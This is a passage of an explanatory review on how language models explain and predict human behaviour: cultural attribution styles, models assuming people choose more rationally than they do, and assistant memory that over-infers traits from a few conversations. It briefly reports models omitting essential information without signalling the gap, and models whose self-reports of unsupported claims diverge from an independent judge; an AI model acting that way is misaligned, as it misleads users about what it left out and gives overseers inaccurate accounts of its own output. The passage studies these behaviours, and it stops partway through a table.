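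A Chinese model might explain behaviour differently from an American one even when both answer in the same language. To separate the effect of a model's country of origin from that of the language, *Beyond Instrumental and Substitutive Paradigms* (Hu, Peng and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-4o and ERNIE 4.5 in both English and Chinese, with 100 responses for each combination. Kaiping Peng had also compared the newspapers in 1994.

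In their attribution task, one member of a team with an important project keeps turning up late. The models rated ten possible reasons, which the researchers combined into a score for individual causes and a score for collective ones. The last column of the table shows the individual score minus the collective score.

| | Individual causes | Collective causes | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| English prompts | 4.74 | 2.93 | 1.81 |
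| Chinese prompts | 4.68 | 3.05 | 1.63 |
| GPT-4o | 4.67 | 2.81 | 1.86 |
| ERNIE 4.5 | 4.75 | 3.17 | 1.58 |

Prompt language had a small effect in the expected direction. Chinese prompts lowered the individual score by 0.06 points (d = 0.23) and raised the collective score by 0.12 (d = 0.34). The individual score changed significantly with language only for ERNIE, not for GPT-4o.

Hu and colleagues were more surprised by the effect of a model's origin. ERNIE scored higher than GPT-4o on collective causes, as they expected of a Chinese model, but also slightly higher on individual causes, which reverses the human pattern. This may be less of a contradiction than it seems, because ERNIE rated both kinds of cause higher, and GPT-4o still favoured individual causes over collective ones by a wider margin (last column). High scores on both are also roughly what one would expect from people who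 explain behaviour by character and context together.

Hu and colleagues adapted the task from a 1999 study of whether people attribute events to the dispositions of individuals or of groups. A high collective score may therefore reflect attributions to the team's character, which are still dispositional.

The two versions of the story also differ. In English, a coworker called "Z" is "consistently" late. In Chinese, the coworker is "often" late and is called Xiao Li, a familiar way of addressing someone named Li. Being consistently late is better evidence of a trait than being often late, so the wording alone could explain a difference of 0.06 points. *Human-AI rating asymmetries across evaluative dimensions in instruction-tuned open-weight language models* also could not separate the effect of language from that of wording, because two of its differences between English and Chinese involved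 words whose meaning had shifted in translation.

The clearest reversals came in other tasks. When describing a picture, models mentioned more background objects in English (10.9 on average) than in Chinese (10.1), although in studies of people, East Asians mentioned more. In another task, models chose which two of three things belong together, for example a seagull, the sky and a dog. East Asians tend to pair the seagull with the sky because the two are related, and Americans tend to pair it with the dog because both are animals. GPT-4o made more of the typically East Asian pairings than ERNIE.

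Language had no effect on the pairings on average because the models moved in opposite directions. ERNIE's score for East Asian pairings fell from 6.78 in English to 5.30 in Chinese, while the published averages imply that GPT-4o's rose from about 7.3 to 8.9. ERNIE therefore matched the human pattern when explaining lateness but reversed it in the pairings. GPT-4o matched the pattern in the pairings, but its explanations of lateness didn't change with language.

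### One style, one per language, or neither?

Some evidence suggests that models have a single, mostly Western style. *Which humans?* (2023) found that early language models' answers resembled those of people in Western, industrialised societies, and that the resemblance fell off quickly elsewhere (r = −0.70). In *The American Ghost in the Machine*, Luther and Brown (2025) gave eight models a survey that scores countries on six dimensions of cultural values. Five models came closest to the United States, including two from the Chinese company DeepSeek, whose models were further from China than from any other country tested. Hu and colleagues also cite research on models' inner workings suggesting that models represent ideas in much the same English-centred form in every language.

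However, these surveys mostly cover values and general habits of thought, and a model with American values may not explain lateness the way Americans do. Some of the results are also odd. Luther and Brown found that GPT-4 and Llama 3.1 came closest to Iran, which is hard to explain by the models' training data.

*The Cultural Psychology of Large Language Models* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) found an Eastern style in GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. On a questionnaire about holistic thinking that includes questions about causes, GPT-3.5 averaged 5.35 and GPT-4 5.01, against a human norm of 4.87. But GPT-3.5 also agreed almost completely with statements about being independent (6.98 out of 7) and scored well above the norm on statements about depending on others. A model that tends to agree with whatever it reads can score as Eastern on one questionnaire and Western on another.

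The best evidence for a separate style in each language is Lu's study, with some support from ERNIE's answers about the late colleague. But the results as a whole best fit a style that depends on the test, because the same model follows the human pattern in one task and reverses it in another, and different models respond to the same change of language in opposite ways. Language may well have a small effect on attribution in the GPT and ERNIE families, but no study has shown this with stories written independently in each language. The studies also don't compare the models' ratings with those of American and Chinese people who read the same stories, so they can show that a model's explanations change but not whose explanations they most resemble. The models in the three attribution tests date from 2023 to 2025, so newer ones may behave differently.

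### What this means for users

A model's style of explanation matters because explanations influence what people do next. *Not That Important Why You Did It* reviews research in which people who attributed a crime to the offender's disposition assigned more blame, expected more reoffending, punished more severely and had less faith in rehabilitation. Similarly, a model's explanation of a colleague's lateness could steer a manager towards a warning or towards a lighter workload.

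If all models explained behaviour in the same Western way, a manager in Chengdu would get an American explanation even when asking in Chinese, and switching to a Chinese model might not help. The manager would have to describe the circumstances and ask the model to consider them.

If models had one style per language, a bilingual manager could get two different explanations of the same colleague's behaviour. People who use English in countries with other habits of explanation would be worst served. In MIT Sloan's *Generative AI’s hidden cultural tendencies* (2025), Zhang gives the example of Singapore and Malaysia, where many people speak English but most English training data comes from more individualistic countries such as the United States. Telling the model where the user lives, as in Lu's experiment, does not reliably solve this. When Luther and Brown told their eight models to answer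 as people from France, all eight gave answers closer to the United States than to France. Llama 3.1 moved further from the intended country in five of six cases.

If the style depends on the test, users can't correct for it by choosing a language or a model, because they don't know which way a question will bias the answer. Asking the same question in two languages would at least reveal some of the instability. Using a model to infer someone's values would run into the same problem. Suppose the colleague is late because he drives his father to hospital every morning. The model might answer one wording by saying that he cares little about his job, and another by saying that he cares a great deal about his family.

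A model should match a culture's style of explanation only when it is predicting how people will explain something. When it has to work out why the colleague was late, it should give every manager the same answer, because the hospital visits happened regardless of the manager's language.

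## Do models assume that people choose more rationally than they do?

To work out what someone values, an observer has to assume something about how well people pursue what they want. In *Large Language Models Assume People are More Rational than We Really are*, Liu, Geng and colleagues (2025) tested which assumption language models make, using five models from 2024 (GPT-4o, GPT-4 Turbo, Claude 3 Opus and two sizes of Llama 3). The models had to predict people's choices (forward inference) and work out preferences from choices (inverse inference).

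### Predicting choices between gambles

The forward task used choices13k, a collection of about 13,000 problems in which people chose between two gambling machines. At least 15 people answered each problem, and the collection records the share who chose each machine. Liu and colleagues used the 9,831 problems that stated all the probabilities and gave participants feedback.

A gamble's expected value is its average payout over many plays. Suppose machine A pays $40 for certain, while machine B pays $100 half the time and nothing otherwise. The expected value of B is

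0.5 × $100 + 0.5 × $0 = $50

Someone who maximizes expected value would choose B, but many people prefer the certain $40. When the chance of winning is small, people tend to favor the gamble instead, and may prefer a 1% chance of $400 (worth $4 on average) to a certain $5.

The models predicted which machine a person would choose. They answered either immediately or after reasoning step by step. The table shows how their predictions correlated with people's real choices and with the choices of someone who maximizes expected value.

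| Model | Immediate: people | Immediate: expected value | Step by step: people | Step by step: expected value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 0.38 | 0.18 | 0.46 | 0.57 |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.53 | 0.34 | 0.62 | 0.80 |
| Claude 3 Opus | not tested | not tested | 0.58 | 0.76 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 0.60 | 0.41 | 0.64 | 0.93 |
| GPT-4o | 0.48 | 0.28 | 0.61 | 0.94 |

People's choices correlated with expected value at only 0.48. Based on the published error figures, GPT-4o predicted, after reasoning, that people would choose the machine with the higher expected value in about 97% of problems. The human figure seems to come from majority choices. If so, most people chose that machine in only about 74% of problems, and GPT-4o could have predicted at most one in nine of the cases where the majority chose the worse machine.

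The immediate predictions matched neither people nor expected value well. When Liu and colleagues fitted 18 theories of choice to GPT-4 Turbo's immediate answers, the best fit implied that the model usually predicted choices as if people weighed probabilities correctly, but sometimes ignored the probabilities. The step-by-step results are probably the better guide to current models, because many of them reason before they answer.

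The models may have solved each problem themselves and reported the solution as a prediction, without assuming anything about people. When GPT-4o chose for itself, its choices correlated with expected value at 0.93, almost the same as its predictions. But it could also predict a less careful chooser. When the prompt described a monkey instead of a man or woman of a given age, the correlation between its predictions and expected value fell from about 0.97 to 0.87. The predictions for the monkey also matched real people's choices better (0.63) than the predictions for people did (at most 0.55).

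### What counts as rational?

In this study, being rational means maximizing expected dollars, which is a narrow standard. Someone who takes the certain $40 may care more about the first $40 than about the next $60, and expected utility theory, economists' usual theory of rational choice, allows for that.

Other choices are harder to defend. *Behavioral Economics of AI* (Bini, Cong and colleagues, 2026) describes a classic pair of questions by Kahneman and Tversky. In the first, people imagine receiving $1,000 and choose between a further $500 for certain and an even chance of a further $1,000 or nothing. Most take the $500. In the second, they imagine receiving $2,000 and choose between losing $500 for certain and an even chance of losing $1,000 or nothing. Most choose the gamble. Yet both questions offer the same final amounts, either $1,500 for certain or an even chance of $1,000 or $2,000.

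The wording of Liu's prompts may also have exaggerated the gap. The prompts described the person as choosing "with the goal of maximizing the amount of dollars received", which nearly gives the models the answer. The person would also receive 10% of the payout as a bonus, and no bonus after a loss, which rewards risk. A machine that pays $30 or loses $20 with equal probability has a lower expected value than one that always pays $10 ($5 against $10), but a higher expected bonus ($1.50 against $1). If the participants played under the same rule, some of their apparent mistakes were sensible.

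When Liu and colleagues asked GPT-4o what percentage of people would choose each machine, its step-by-step answers still correlated more strongly with expected value (0.85) than with people's choices (0.58). The gap therefore doesn't come only from forcing the models to name one machine.

### Working back from a choice to a preference

The inverse task comes from an experiment that Jern and colleagues published in 2017. Participants saw 47 choices that someone had made between bags of coloured candies. They ranked the choices by how strongly each suggested that the person liked a particular colour, such as black. In a second version, the options were sets of electric shocks.

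Psychologists usually model this kind of inference in two steps. The first is a rule for how people choose, called the softmax rule:

P(choose option j | u) = exp(U_j) ÷ Σ exp(U_k)

Here u stands for the values that the person places on the items, U_j is the total value of the items in option j, and the sum runs over all the options. This is a form of the Boltzmann rationality described at the start. The second step uses Bayes' rule to work back from the choice to the values:

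P(u | choice) = P(choice | u) × P(u) ÷ P(choice)

Suppose a girl takes a bag with one black candy and leaves a bag with a red one and a blue one. Red and blue candies are worth 1 each to her, and black ones are worth either 1 or 3, with equal probability. If black is worth 3, she makes this choice with probability e³ ÷ (e³ + e²) = 0.73. If it is worth 1, the probability is e ÷ (e + e²) = 0.27. After her choice, the probability that she especially likes black candies is therefore

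0.73 ÷ (0.73 + 0.27) = 73%

If the other bag had held only a red candy, the answer would have been 64%, so giving up two candies is stronger evidence than giving up one. If there had been no other bag, her choice would have shown nothing, and the answer would have stayed at 50%.

The result also depends on how reliably she chooses what she likes. If differences in value affected her choices only half as much, the 73% would fall to 62%.

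The language models compared the 47 choices two at a time, and Liu and colleagues ranked the choices by how many comparisons each one won. They then compared these rankings with the rankings of people and several rational models. The table uses the rational model that ranks choices by the probability that the target is the item the person values most. All the language models reasoned step by step.

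| | Candies: people | Candies: rational model | Shocks: people | Shocks: rational model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 0.66 | 0.62 | 0.53 | 0.40 |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.92 | 0.89 | 0.68 | 0.57 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0.74 | 0.59 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.77 | 0.63 |
| GPT-4o | 0.97 | 0.94 | 0.87 | 0.74 |
| People | 1.00 | 0.98 | 1.00 | 0.93 |

So people interpret each other's choices almost as if everyone chose rationally, and GPT-4o does much the same. People and the rational model differ more on the shocks, which makes those results more informative. If GPT-4o and the participants had departed from the rational model independently, their rankings would have correlated at roughly 0.74 × 0.93 = 0.69. The actual correlation was 0.87, so they seem to depart from it in some of the same ways. Liu and colleagues suggest that models and people may use some of the same shortcuts.

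### Matching what people expect or what they do

GPT-4o therefore interpreted other people's choices much as people do, but was considerably worse at predicting what people would choose. We would expect this from a model that had learned people's assumptions about each other, including the mistaken ones. So when a model infers someone's values, its account of their preferences can seem right to nearly everyone and still depend on false assumptions about how people choose.

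The two correlations, 0.97 and 0.61, are not directly comparable, though. The ranking task was simple, and averaging over about 40 participants removed most of the noise. In the gambling task, GPT-4o named one machine while the human figure was a percentage, so even if it had predicted the majority choice perfectly, the correlation would have been below 1.

Liu and colleagues also didn't ask people to predict each other's gambles. They cite a 2006 study by Faro and Rottenstreich, which found that people expect others to be less averse to risk, or less drawn to it, than they are. People therefore make a mistake similar to the models', but it isn't known whether theirs is as large.

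The source of the models' assumption is also uncertain. Liu and colleagues suggest that editing removes errors of logic from books and articles before models learn from them, which would be another kind of reporting bias. Training on human ratings could have a similar effect if raters prefer answers that match their expectations.

An error that models share with their users is hard to notice. Researchers often judge a model's imitation of people by whether it seems human, and those who overestimate how rationally people choose will approve of a simulated person who is too rational.

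Liu and colleagues therefore propose training separate models to match human expectations and to match human behaviour. A model trained to match expectations should drop habits such as cutting corners to save effort, while a model that simulates people should keep them. Working out what the colleague who was late values requires a model that simulates people, although his manager might find the other model's answer more convincing.

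Both tasks are abstract, and people outside a laboratory seldom know the exact odds. The candy task also assumes that values add up, although a second candy may be worth less than the first. The gambling data combine many people's choices and include no personal details, so they can't show whether a model could learn one person's habits. Liu and colleagues also warn that models are sensitive to the wording of a prompt, although changing the imaginary person's age and sex made little difference.

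### Guessing what other people will guess

Games can also show how sophisticated a player thinks other people are. In one game, everyone picks a number from 0 to 100, and whoever is closest to two-thirds of the average wins. Someone who expects an average of 50 should pick 33. Someone who expects everyone else to pick 33 should pick 22, and so on down to 0. If everyone were perfectly rational and knew that the others were too, they would all pick 0.

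In *Strategizing with AI*, Alekseenko, Dagaev and colleagues (2025) had five models play 16 versions of this game that researchers had already run with people. The prompt described the opponents and told the model it belonged to their group and had the same skills. The table shows average guesses in four of the games with 18 players. The winning number is calculated from the people's average guess.

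| Fraction and opponents | People | Winning number | Claude Sonnet 4 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | GPT-4o | GPT-4o mini | Llama 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half, students of various subjects | 27.1 | 13.5 | 12.7 | 9.2 | 20.4 | 19.6 | 2.0 |
| Two-thirds, students of various subjects | 36.7 | 24.5 | 16.2 | 14.9 | 22.0 | 22.2 | 2.8 |
| Two-thirds, first-year economics students | 29.3 | 19.5 | 20.6 | 23.3 | 26.1 | 23.7 | 15.9 |
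| Two-thirds, game theory conference | 19.0 | 12.7 | 15.3 | 7.4 | 20.5 | 21.6 | 0.7 |

All five models guessed lower than the students did. HSE University's *AI Overestimates How Smart People Are, According to HSE Economists* concludes that models play "too smart" and lose because they expect people to be more logical than they are.

However, the winning number is always below the average, so a player who understood the students perfectly would also have guessed below their average. GPT-4o's guess of 20.4 in the first game was too high to win. If it was trying to win, it expected the students to average about 41, but they averaged 27, so it underestimated how rationally they would play. Claude Sonnet 4 clearly overestimated the students' rationality in the second game but was nearly right in the first and third. Only Llama 4 guessed too low every time.

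The university's conclusion fits better if the models were imitating a typical student, as the prompt may have led them to do. Their guesses should then have matched the students' average, but all five models were too sophisticated in the first three games. Alekseenko and colleagues didn't ask the models what average they expected, which would have settled the matter.

Larger models also tended to guess closer to 0. In the second game, Llama models' average guess fell from 53.0 with 1 billion parameters to 17.7 with 405 billion. But the models' logic had gaps. None of their explanations included the fact that a guess of 0 can never lose in the two-player version.

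### Has the gap narrowed?

Nobody seems to have repeated Liu's two tasks on a model from 2025 or 2026. The indirect evidence gives little reason to think newer models predict people's mistakes much better.

Newer models' choices are at least as rational as people's. Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik (2026), in *Mind the (DH) Gap!*, gave 20 models and 360 people the same choices between gambles. The choices of three leading reasoning models, GPT-5.1, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, correlated at 0.86 to 1 with the choices that would maximize expected payoff. People's choices correlated at 0.14, partly because Ge and colleagues picked gambles on which people tend to depart from this rule. Conversational models' correlations were below 0.5, and comparisons between related open models suggest that training in mathematical reasoning explains much of the difference between conversational and reasoning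 models. *Sparks of Rationality* (2026) found that models responded more sharply to differences in expected value when they could think before answering.

In Liu's study, the models' own choices were nearly the same as their predictions of people's choices. So although a model can choose rationally and still predict that people won't, the trend towards more rational choices is at least a warning sign that models overestimate how rational people are. In Ge's study, all the models became more like people when the prompt replaced stated probabilities with a list of past payouts. People usually learn about risks from past outcomes, so tests with exact odds may overstate how rational a model would predict people to be in everyday life.

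Studies that ask models to predict or play real people are more relevant. *Predicting Effects, Missing Distributions* (2025) repeated experiments on business decisions and found that simulated participants made many of the same errors as people, but smaller ones. In one forecasting task, for example, participants should have ignored random changes, but people's forecasts moved 59% of the way towards each new figure. Every model's forecasts moved less. *SimBench* (2025) tested 45 models on 20 sets of human data and concluded that even the best had limited ability to simulate people, though larger models did better.

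*BehaviorBench* (Huang, Xie and colleagues, 2026) covers the newest models tested this way. One task was to predict a person's next move in a repeated game, on a scale from 0 to 100. Claude Opus 5 was off by 17.7 points on average, slightly better than Claude Opus 4.6 (19.3). GPT-5.6 Sol was off by 22.0, worse than the older GPT-4.1 (18.1). Claude Opus 5's answers across nine tasks also varied only about half as much as people's. These figures show that the models still mispredict people, but they don't show whether the models overestimate how rational people are.

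Huang and colleagues also had the models play the two-thirds game against recorded human players. The best models won 17% of their games, while GPT-5.6 Sol won 10%. How good these rates are depends on the number of players. In a group of 18, an average player would win about 6% of the time.

By contrast, Bini and colleagues found that larger and newer models gave more human-like answers to questions about preferences, such as the pair about $1,000 and $2,000. Claude 3 Opus gave the typical human answer to four of six such questions, and the older Claude 2 to only one. On questions about probability and evidence, more advanced models gave more rational answers. The models date from 2023 and 2024. Because the questions are famous, the larger models may have remembered how people usually answer them. *Do LLMs Choose Like Humans?* (2026) makes the more general point that a model can make the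 same choices as people without reaching them in the same way.

Models also don't always err towards selfish calculation. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026) found that models agreed much less when they could cooperate than when they competed. Teo (2026), in *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games*, had Qwen2.5 models play a ten-round game in which four players could contribute tokens to a shared pot. Each token contributed returned 0.4 tokens to every player, so contributing helped the group but cost the giver. People usually start by contributing about half their tokens, then give less as others hold back. The models' contributions stayed level or rose. Someone who used these models to predict a real group's behaviour would overestimate people's patience with freeloaders.

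## What do AI assistants conclude about a user from a few conversations?

Many AI assistants now keep notes on their users so that they can use earlier conversations in later ones. An assistant's general assumptions about people start to affect individual users through these notes. If the notes contain more than the user revealed (over-inference), later answers may repeat the mistake.

### How assistant memory works

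Suppose a student asks an assistant for quick dinners because it is exam week. A typical system handles this in five steps:

1. Extraction: a model reads the chat and picks out statements about the user that may be useful later, such as "asked for quick dinners during exam week".
2. Storage: the system saves the statement as a short note, often with a date.
3. Summary: to save space, a model merges the notes into a profile, which now contains "prefers quick meals".
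4. Retrieval: a month later, the student asks what to cook for her parents' anniversary. The system searches the profile for entries on similar topics and finds this one.
5. Insertion: the system adds the entry to the prompt along with her question, and the model suggests a fifteen-minute pasta.

Some systems skip the summary, or add every note to every prompt. In this example, the third step drops the mention of exams, and the model that answers the student can't take them into account because it isn't given the original chat.

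Panthi, Yeamin and colleagues measured a small version of this loss in *Memory Consolidation Flattens the Temporal Shape of User Facts* (2026). They gave models pairs of statements such as "I am working at Corvida", which suggests that the job may be temporary, and "I work at Corvida". In 210 of 381 pairs, the model's note changed the first to "works" and left the second alone. The reverse never happened. All 11 models tested showed the same one-way loss, as did three memory programs that developers can install. The loss was less common in statements from existing collections of conversations, where each of the three main models changed roughly a fifth to a third of the statements.

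The wording affected what some models did later. When GLM-5.2 completed a task using an eight-month-old note, it acted without checking with the user for 64% of the "works" notes and 40% of the "is working" notes. Other models showed a smaller difference, no difference, or the opposite pattern. In another test, notes that kept the user's own words preserved the distinction.

An assistant can also turn a single remark into a general trait. In an experiment in *Remembered as Brief* (Cahyono, 2026), users mentioned while chatting about something else, such as organising a garage, that they get anxious and are hopeless with numbers and forms. Five models recorded this in 78% to 100% of their notes. When the users later asked about unrelated decisions, four of the models left out essential information 5 to 14 percentage points more often than they did without the note. They usually didn't indicate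 that anything was missing.

Part of that increase came from merely having had an earlier chat. Only DeepSeek V4 Pro clearly left out more than it did after the same chat without the remark. The users had also described themselves in general terms, so it was reasonable for the models to record a trait, but it was a mistake to let that trait determine which facts the users received.

### How much do models make up?

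In *The Personalization Mirage*, Sun, Zhang and Sheng (2026) tested how much models infer about a user from a few facts. They created 150 imaginary users, of whom a third fitted common stereotypes, a third defied them, and a third did neither. Each user revealed three facts, for example that they are a software engineer, went rock climbing last weekend, and have a cat that knocked over their coffee. Twelve models then performed six tasks for each user: writing a dating profile, planning a weekend, writing a letter of recommendation, choosing a birthday gift, describing the user's flat, and naming the user's main source of stress.

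Another model, Claude Opus 4.7, sorted the resulting 143,616 claims about users into four grades:

- Grounded claims repeat what the user said.
- Reasonable claims go one common-sense step further.
- Stereotype claims rely on the user's group, such as the claim that a software engineer's flat has a modern, functional design.
- Fabricated claims have no basis, such as the claim that the flat has warm lighting and a few plants.

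The last two grades count as over-inference. A human annotator checked 400 claims and agreed with the model on whether a claim was over-inference in 95% of cases. The models also graded their own claims, and the last column of the table shows the results. All figures are percentages of a model's claims.

| Model | Stereotype | Fabricated | Over-inference, judge | Over-inference, own report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
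| Qwen3-8B | 9.3 | 39.4 | 48.7 | 13.0 |
| DeepSeek-v4-pro | 10.7 | 34.7 | 45.4 | 40.8 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 7.1 | 38.0 | 45.1 | 20.1 |
| DeepSeek-v4-flash | 10.3 | 34.3 | 44.6 | 33.0 |
| Qwen3.6-plus | 11.8 | 32.7 | 44.5 | 45.4 |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 12.5 | 30.6 | 43.1 | 58.2 |
| Gemini-3-flash | 12.8 | 28.3 | 41.1 | 41.1 |
| GLM-5.1 | 12.2 | 28.0 | 40.2 | 49.6 |
| GPT-5.5 | 9.4 | 29.0 | 38.5 | 46.4 |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 8.6 | 29.0 | 37.6 | 49.0 |
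| Claude-Opus-4-6 | 10.7 | 24.7 | 35.4 | 41.6 |
| Gemini-3.1-pro | 11.3 | 23.8 | 35.1 | 43.2 |

These rates probably overstate how often the models draw unsupported conclusions about users, because some of the tasks require making details up. Three facts about work, climbing and a cat are not enough to describe a stranger's flat, and 57.8% of the claims in that task were over-inference. The figure was 27.0% for the birthday gift task, where a model could simply use the fact about climbing. When the researchers instead asked the models to list what they could infer from the three facts, the judge found only 0.7% to 4.6% of the answers incorrect.

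Models that reported less over-inference tended to have more of it according to the judge (rank correlation −0.60). Sun and colleagues call this result exploratory, and the 95% confidence interval runs from −0.90 to +0.06. The result also depends heavily on two older or smaller models, Qwen3-8B and GPT-4o-mini. Without them, the correlation in the table weakens to −0.33. Self-reports were more useful within a single model, where they usually gave a fair indication of which answers the judge would fault most.

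A small pilot tracked the models' notes on two imaginary users over eight rounds of conversation. GPT-5.5's notes grew from about 19 inferred attributes to 125. They still listed an "urban professional lifestyle" after the user described visiting a big city for fun for the first time. Some growth was inevitable, however, because the prompt had told the models to keep earlier attributes.

### Evidence from real users

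Invented users may be easier for models to describe accurately than real ones. Zhang, Liu and August (2026), in *Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization*, collected 550 real conversations from 50 users of a public chat archive. Llama 3.3 70B extracted user attributes from these and from synthetic conversations, and three people made 5,949 judgements on a sample of the attributes. These reviewers found problems with an additional 22% of the attributes when the conversations were real.

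The researchers had GPT-5.4 sort the 1,225 cases that annotators had marked as uncertain. In 53.9% of them, the model had generalised too far from narrow evidence, for instance by concluding that someone who asked for one translation "is learning French". In 20.3%, the excerpt contained no evidence for the attribute. In 16.1%, the model had mistaken the content of a task for a fact about the user, for example by crediting someone with five years of marketing experience from a fictional cover letter.

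The annotators did not know the users and agreed with each other only moderately, so some of the attributes they doubted may be true. The errors seem easy to reduce. In a trial with 250 attributes, a small checking model flagged unsupported ones and sent them back for revision. This raised the share that people accepted from 58% to over 90%.

*The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (Dash, Das and colleagues, 2026) examined the memories ChatGPT had saved from conversations with its users. Eighty users requested their data from OpenAI and donated it, and ChatGPT had saved 2,050 memories for 65 of them. Only 4% of these memories followed a message containing a word such as "remember" or "save". ChatGPT created the other 96% without being asked, although the word search may have missed some requests.

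Most of the memories that users hadn't asked ChatGPT to save recorded what they had said. GPT-4o rated 77% of all memories as stated or paraphrased from the user's messages, 14% as logically inferred, 5% as weakly supported and 4% as unsupported. When one user asked for bands like Nirvana, ChatGPT saved "User likes Nirvana", which GPT-4o rated as weakly supported. About 38% of the memories recorded something the user wanted, so ChatGPT was keeping a rough record of people's preferences.

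Dash and colleagues also report that 84% of the memories were directly grounded in users' own text, but their method suggests that this figure is the average share of a memory's words that also appear in the user's messages or in earlier memories. A memory that leaves out the situation can still score well, because all its words may come from the user. Since earlier memories count as a source, a mistake in one can also count as support for a later mistake.

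The share of unsupported claims is much lower here than in the experiment with imaginary users, mainly because the studies measured different things. ChatGPT chose what to save from long conversations, while the other models wrote letters and dating profiles from three facts. Neither study counted how often a correct note left out the circumstances that explained it.

### What happens when the assistant uses the profile

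Even an accurate record of a user's preference can be irrelevant to a request. Feng, Gan and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Personalized Memory Shape LLM Behavior?*, give the example of someone who likes music with a strong rhythm and asks for audio to fall asleep to. Their test, RPEval, pairs a stored preference with a request, and the test-taker decides whether to ignore the preference, let it support the answer or let it dominate the answer. When the right choice was to ignore it, people were correct 86% of the time, GPT-5 12%, and the best model, DeepSeek-V3, 38%.

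To reduce these errors, Feng and colleagues had models consider how the user would have worded the request:

P(i | q, m) ∝ P(q | i, m) × P(i | m)

Here i is what the user might want, q is the request, and m is the stored memory. The first term on the right is the probability that someone who wanted i would word the request this way, and the second is how plausible i is given the memory. If the student wanted a quick anniversary dinner, she would probably have asked for one, so the missing word "quick" counts against using the note.

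Models can't state the first probability reliably, so the method has the model write the request that a user with each possible intention would make. It ranks the intentions by how closely these requests match the real one, ranks them again by plausibility, and picks the intention with the lowest sum of ranks. In tests with several memories, the model handled every memory correctly in 24% of cases, compared with 7% using the best ordinary prompt. The method also fixed about 80% of a set of known failures from a commercial assistant. It may work less well for people who trust the assistant's memory, since they have less reason to repeat a preference that still applies.

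*PairPref* (Lu, Wu and Zhang, 2026) tested newer models on 1,227 pairs of situations. The user's preference and request were the same in both situations, but the preference suited only one. When writing their own answers, the models used the preference in both situations in 71% (GPT-6 Astra) to 92% (Grok 4.6) of pairs. Both answers were appropriate in at most 18.3% of pairs. These figures exclude answers that offered an option for each possibility, some of which may have been sensible.

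One user in the test drinks only hand-poured coffee but has just enough credit left for coffee from the self-service urn. When Claude Opus 5 chose from four replies, it picked the one recommending the urn coffee. When it wrote its own answer, it told the user to skip the urn and go to another shop later. Most of the models did much better when choosing replies than when writing them, so they can often recognise that a preference doesn't fit the situation and still follow it.

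Facts about a user can also change how a model interprets other people. In *The Personalization Trap*, Fang, Xu and colleagues (2026) gave 15 models a standard test of emotional understanding along with a profile of the user. In one question, Kevin, who is not the user, unexpectedly learns that he will be promoted, and the right answer is that he feels joy. In the paper's illustration, a model answers "pride" when the user is privileged and "relief" when the user is disadvantaged.

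| Model | No profile | Privileged user | Disadvantaged user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 90.9% | 80.1% | 77.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 84.9% | 81.6% | 76.6% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 78.6% | 76.0% | 70.8% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 63.6% | 58.7% | 65.6% |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 63.6% | 69.9% | 69.5% |

Fang and colleagues removed the questions whose answers might reasonably depend on a person's background, so the user profiles should have made no difference. But several of the stronger models were less accurate for disadvantaged users, while Qwen2.5 was more accurate for them. Claude was affected far more by whether it was given a profile than by which one. The models are fairly old, and newer ones may be less affected.

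### Is this correspondence bias?

The note "prefers quick meals" looks like correspondence bias, since it turns a request prompted by exams into a lasting preference. But a model could write the same note without believing it, because the format has no room for circumstances. Zhang and colleagues, for example, define a user attribute as a stable, long-term and "context-independent" statement. A model that follows this definition has to either leave out the exams or save nothing.

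There is some evidence that models can supply information that their notes leave out. When Panthi and colleagues asked models whether a fact from eight months earlier was still safe to assume, almost every model answered "no" for nearly every fact, including models that had removed the hint that it might be temporary. Models also make few errors when listing what they can infer from three facts. Both results suggest that much of the loss occurs when models compress information into notes.

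Researchers could test this directly by asking a model, right after the chat, what the student would like to cook in an ordinary week. If the model answers that it can't tell but still saves "prefers quick meals", the error comes from compressing the chat into a note. If it predicts that she will want quick meals as strongly as it would for someone who gave no reason for wanting them, it has ignored the exams, which is correspondence bias. Nobody appears to have published this comparison.

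Stereotyping is easier to detect. It accounted for about a quarter of the over-inference in the study of imaginary users. Models over-inferred in 44.8% of claims about users who fitted stereotypes and 37.0% of claims about users who defied them. The rest of the over-inference consisted of details the models made up, which neither stereotypes nor correspondence bias explains well.

Poor retrieval can't explain the results from PairPref, because the researchers put the right preference into the prompt. Searching by topic wouldn't have helped, since a preference about coffee is relevant to a question about coffee in both situations. A classifier that saw only the preference and the request marked the preference as useful in both situations for 99.4% of pairs. The models gave a known preference more weight than the person's present circumstances. This resembles correspondence bias, but it may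 just be a tendency to use whatever the prompt contains.

Compression and the overuse of stored preferences are the explanations with the most support. Stereotyping plays a smaller part, and correspondence bias remains possible. Any of these could give the student the same unsuitable pasta recipe, but the remedies differ. For example, teaching a model about correspondence bias won't help if its notes have no place to record the user's situation.

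Some newer designs limit what an assistant concludes from a few conversations. *Jarvis* (2026) describes a voice assistant that keeps the remark "only sixty tonight" with the shopping task and otherwise saves only lasting facts that the user states explicitly. The system in *Qwen-Audio-Agent Technical Report* (2026) can add an inferred preference only after consistent evidence from several sessions, and it lets the current request override that preference. But three requests for quick dinners during one exam week would look like consistent evidence, so the system would also need to check that the requests came from different situations.

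### The case for trait summaries

Trait summaries are useful because users often ask about things they have never discussed. *PACIFIC* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a friend who likes new experiences, feels drained at parties and avoids small talk, but once mentioned a rooftop party. If the friend asks what to do on Saturday, a search by topic finds the party. Someone who had noticed that the friend is introverted would suggest trying something new alone or with a few close friends.

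The researchers tested this idea with the "Big Five" personality traits: openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism. They gave a model five of a user's preferences, then asked it which of four answers the user would prefer on a different subject. The table shows how often the model was right on the researchers' own questions, where guessing would give 25%, and on an existing question set, PrefEval.

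| Preferences in the prompt | Own questions | PrefEval |
|---|---|---|
| None | 25.8% | 46.3% |
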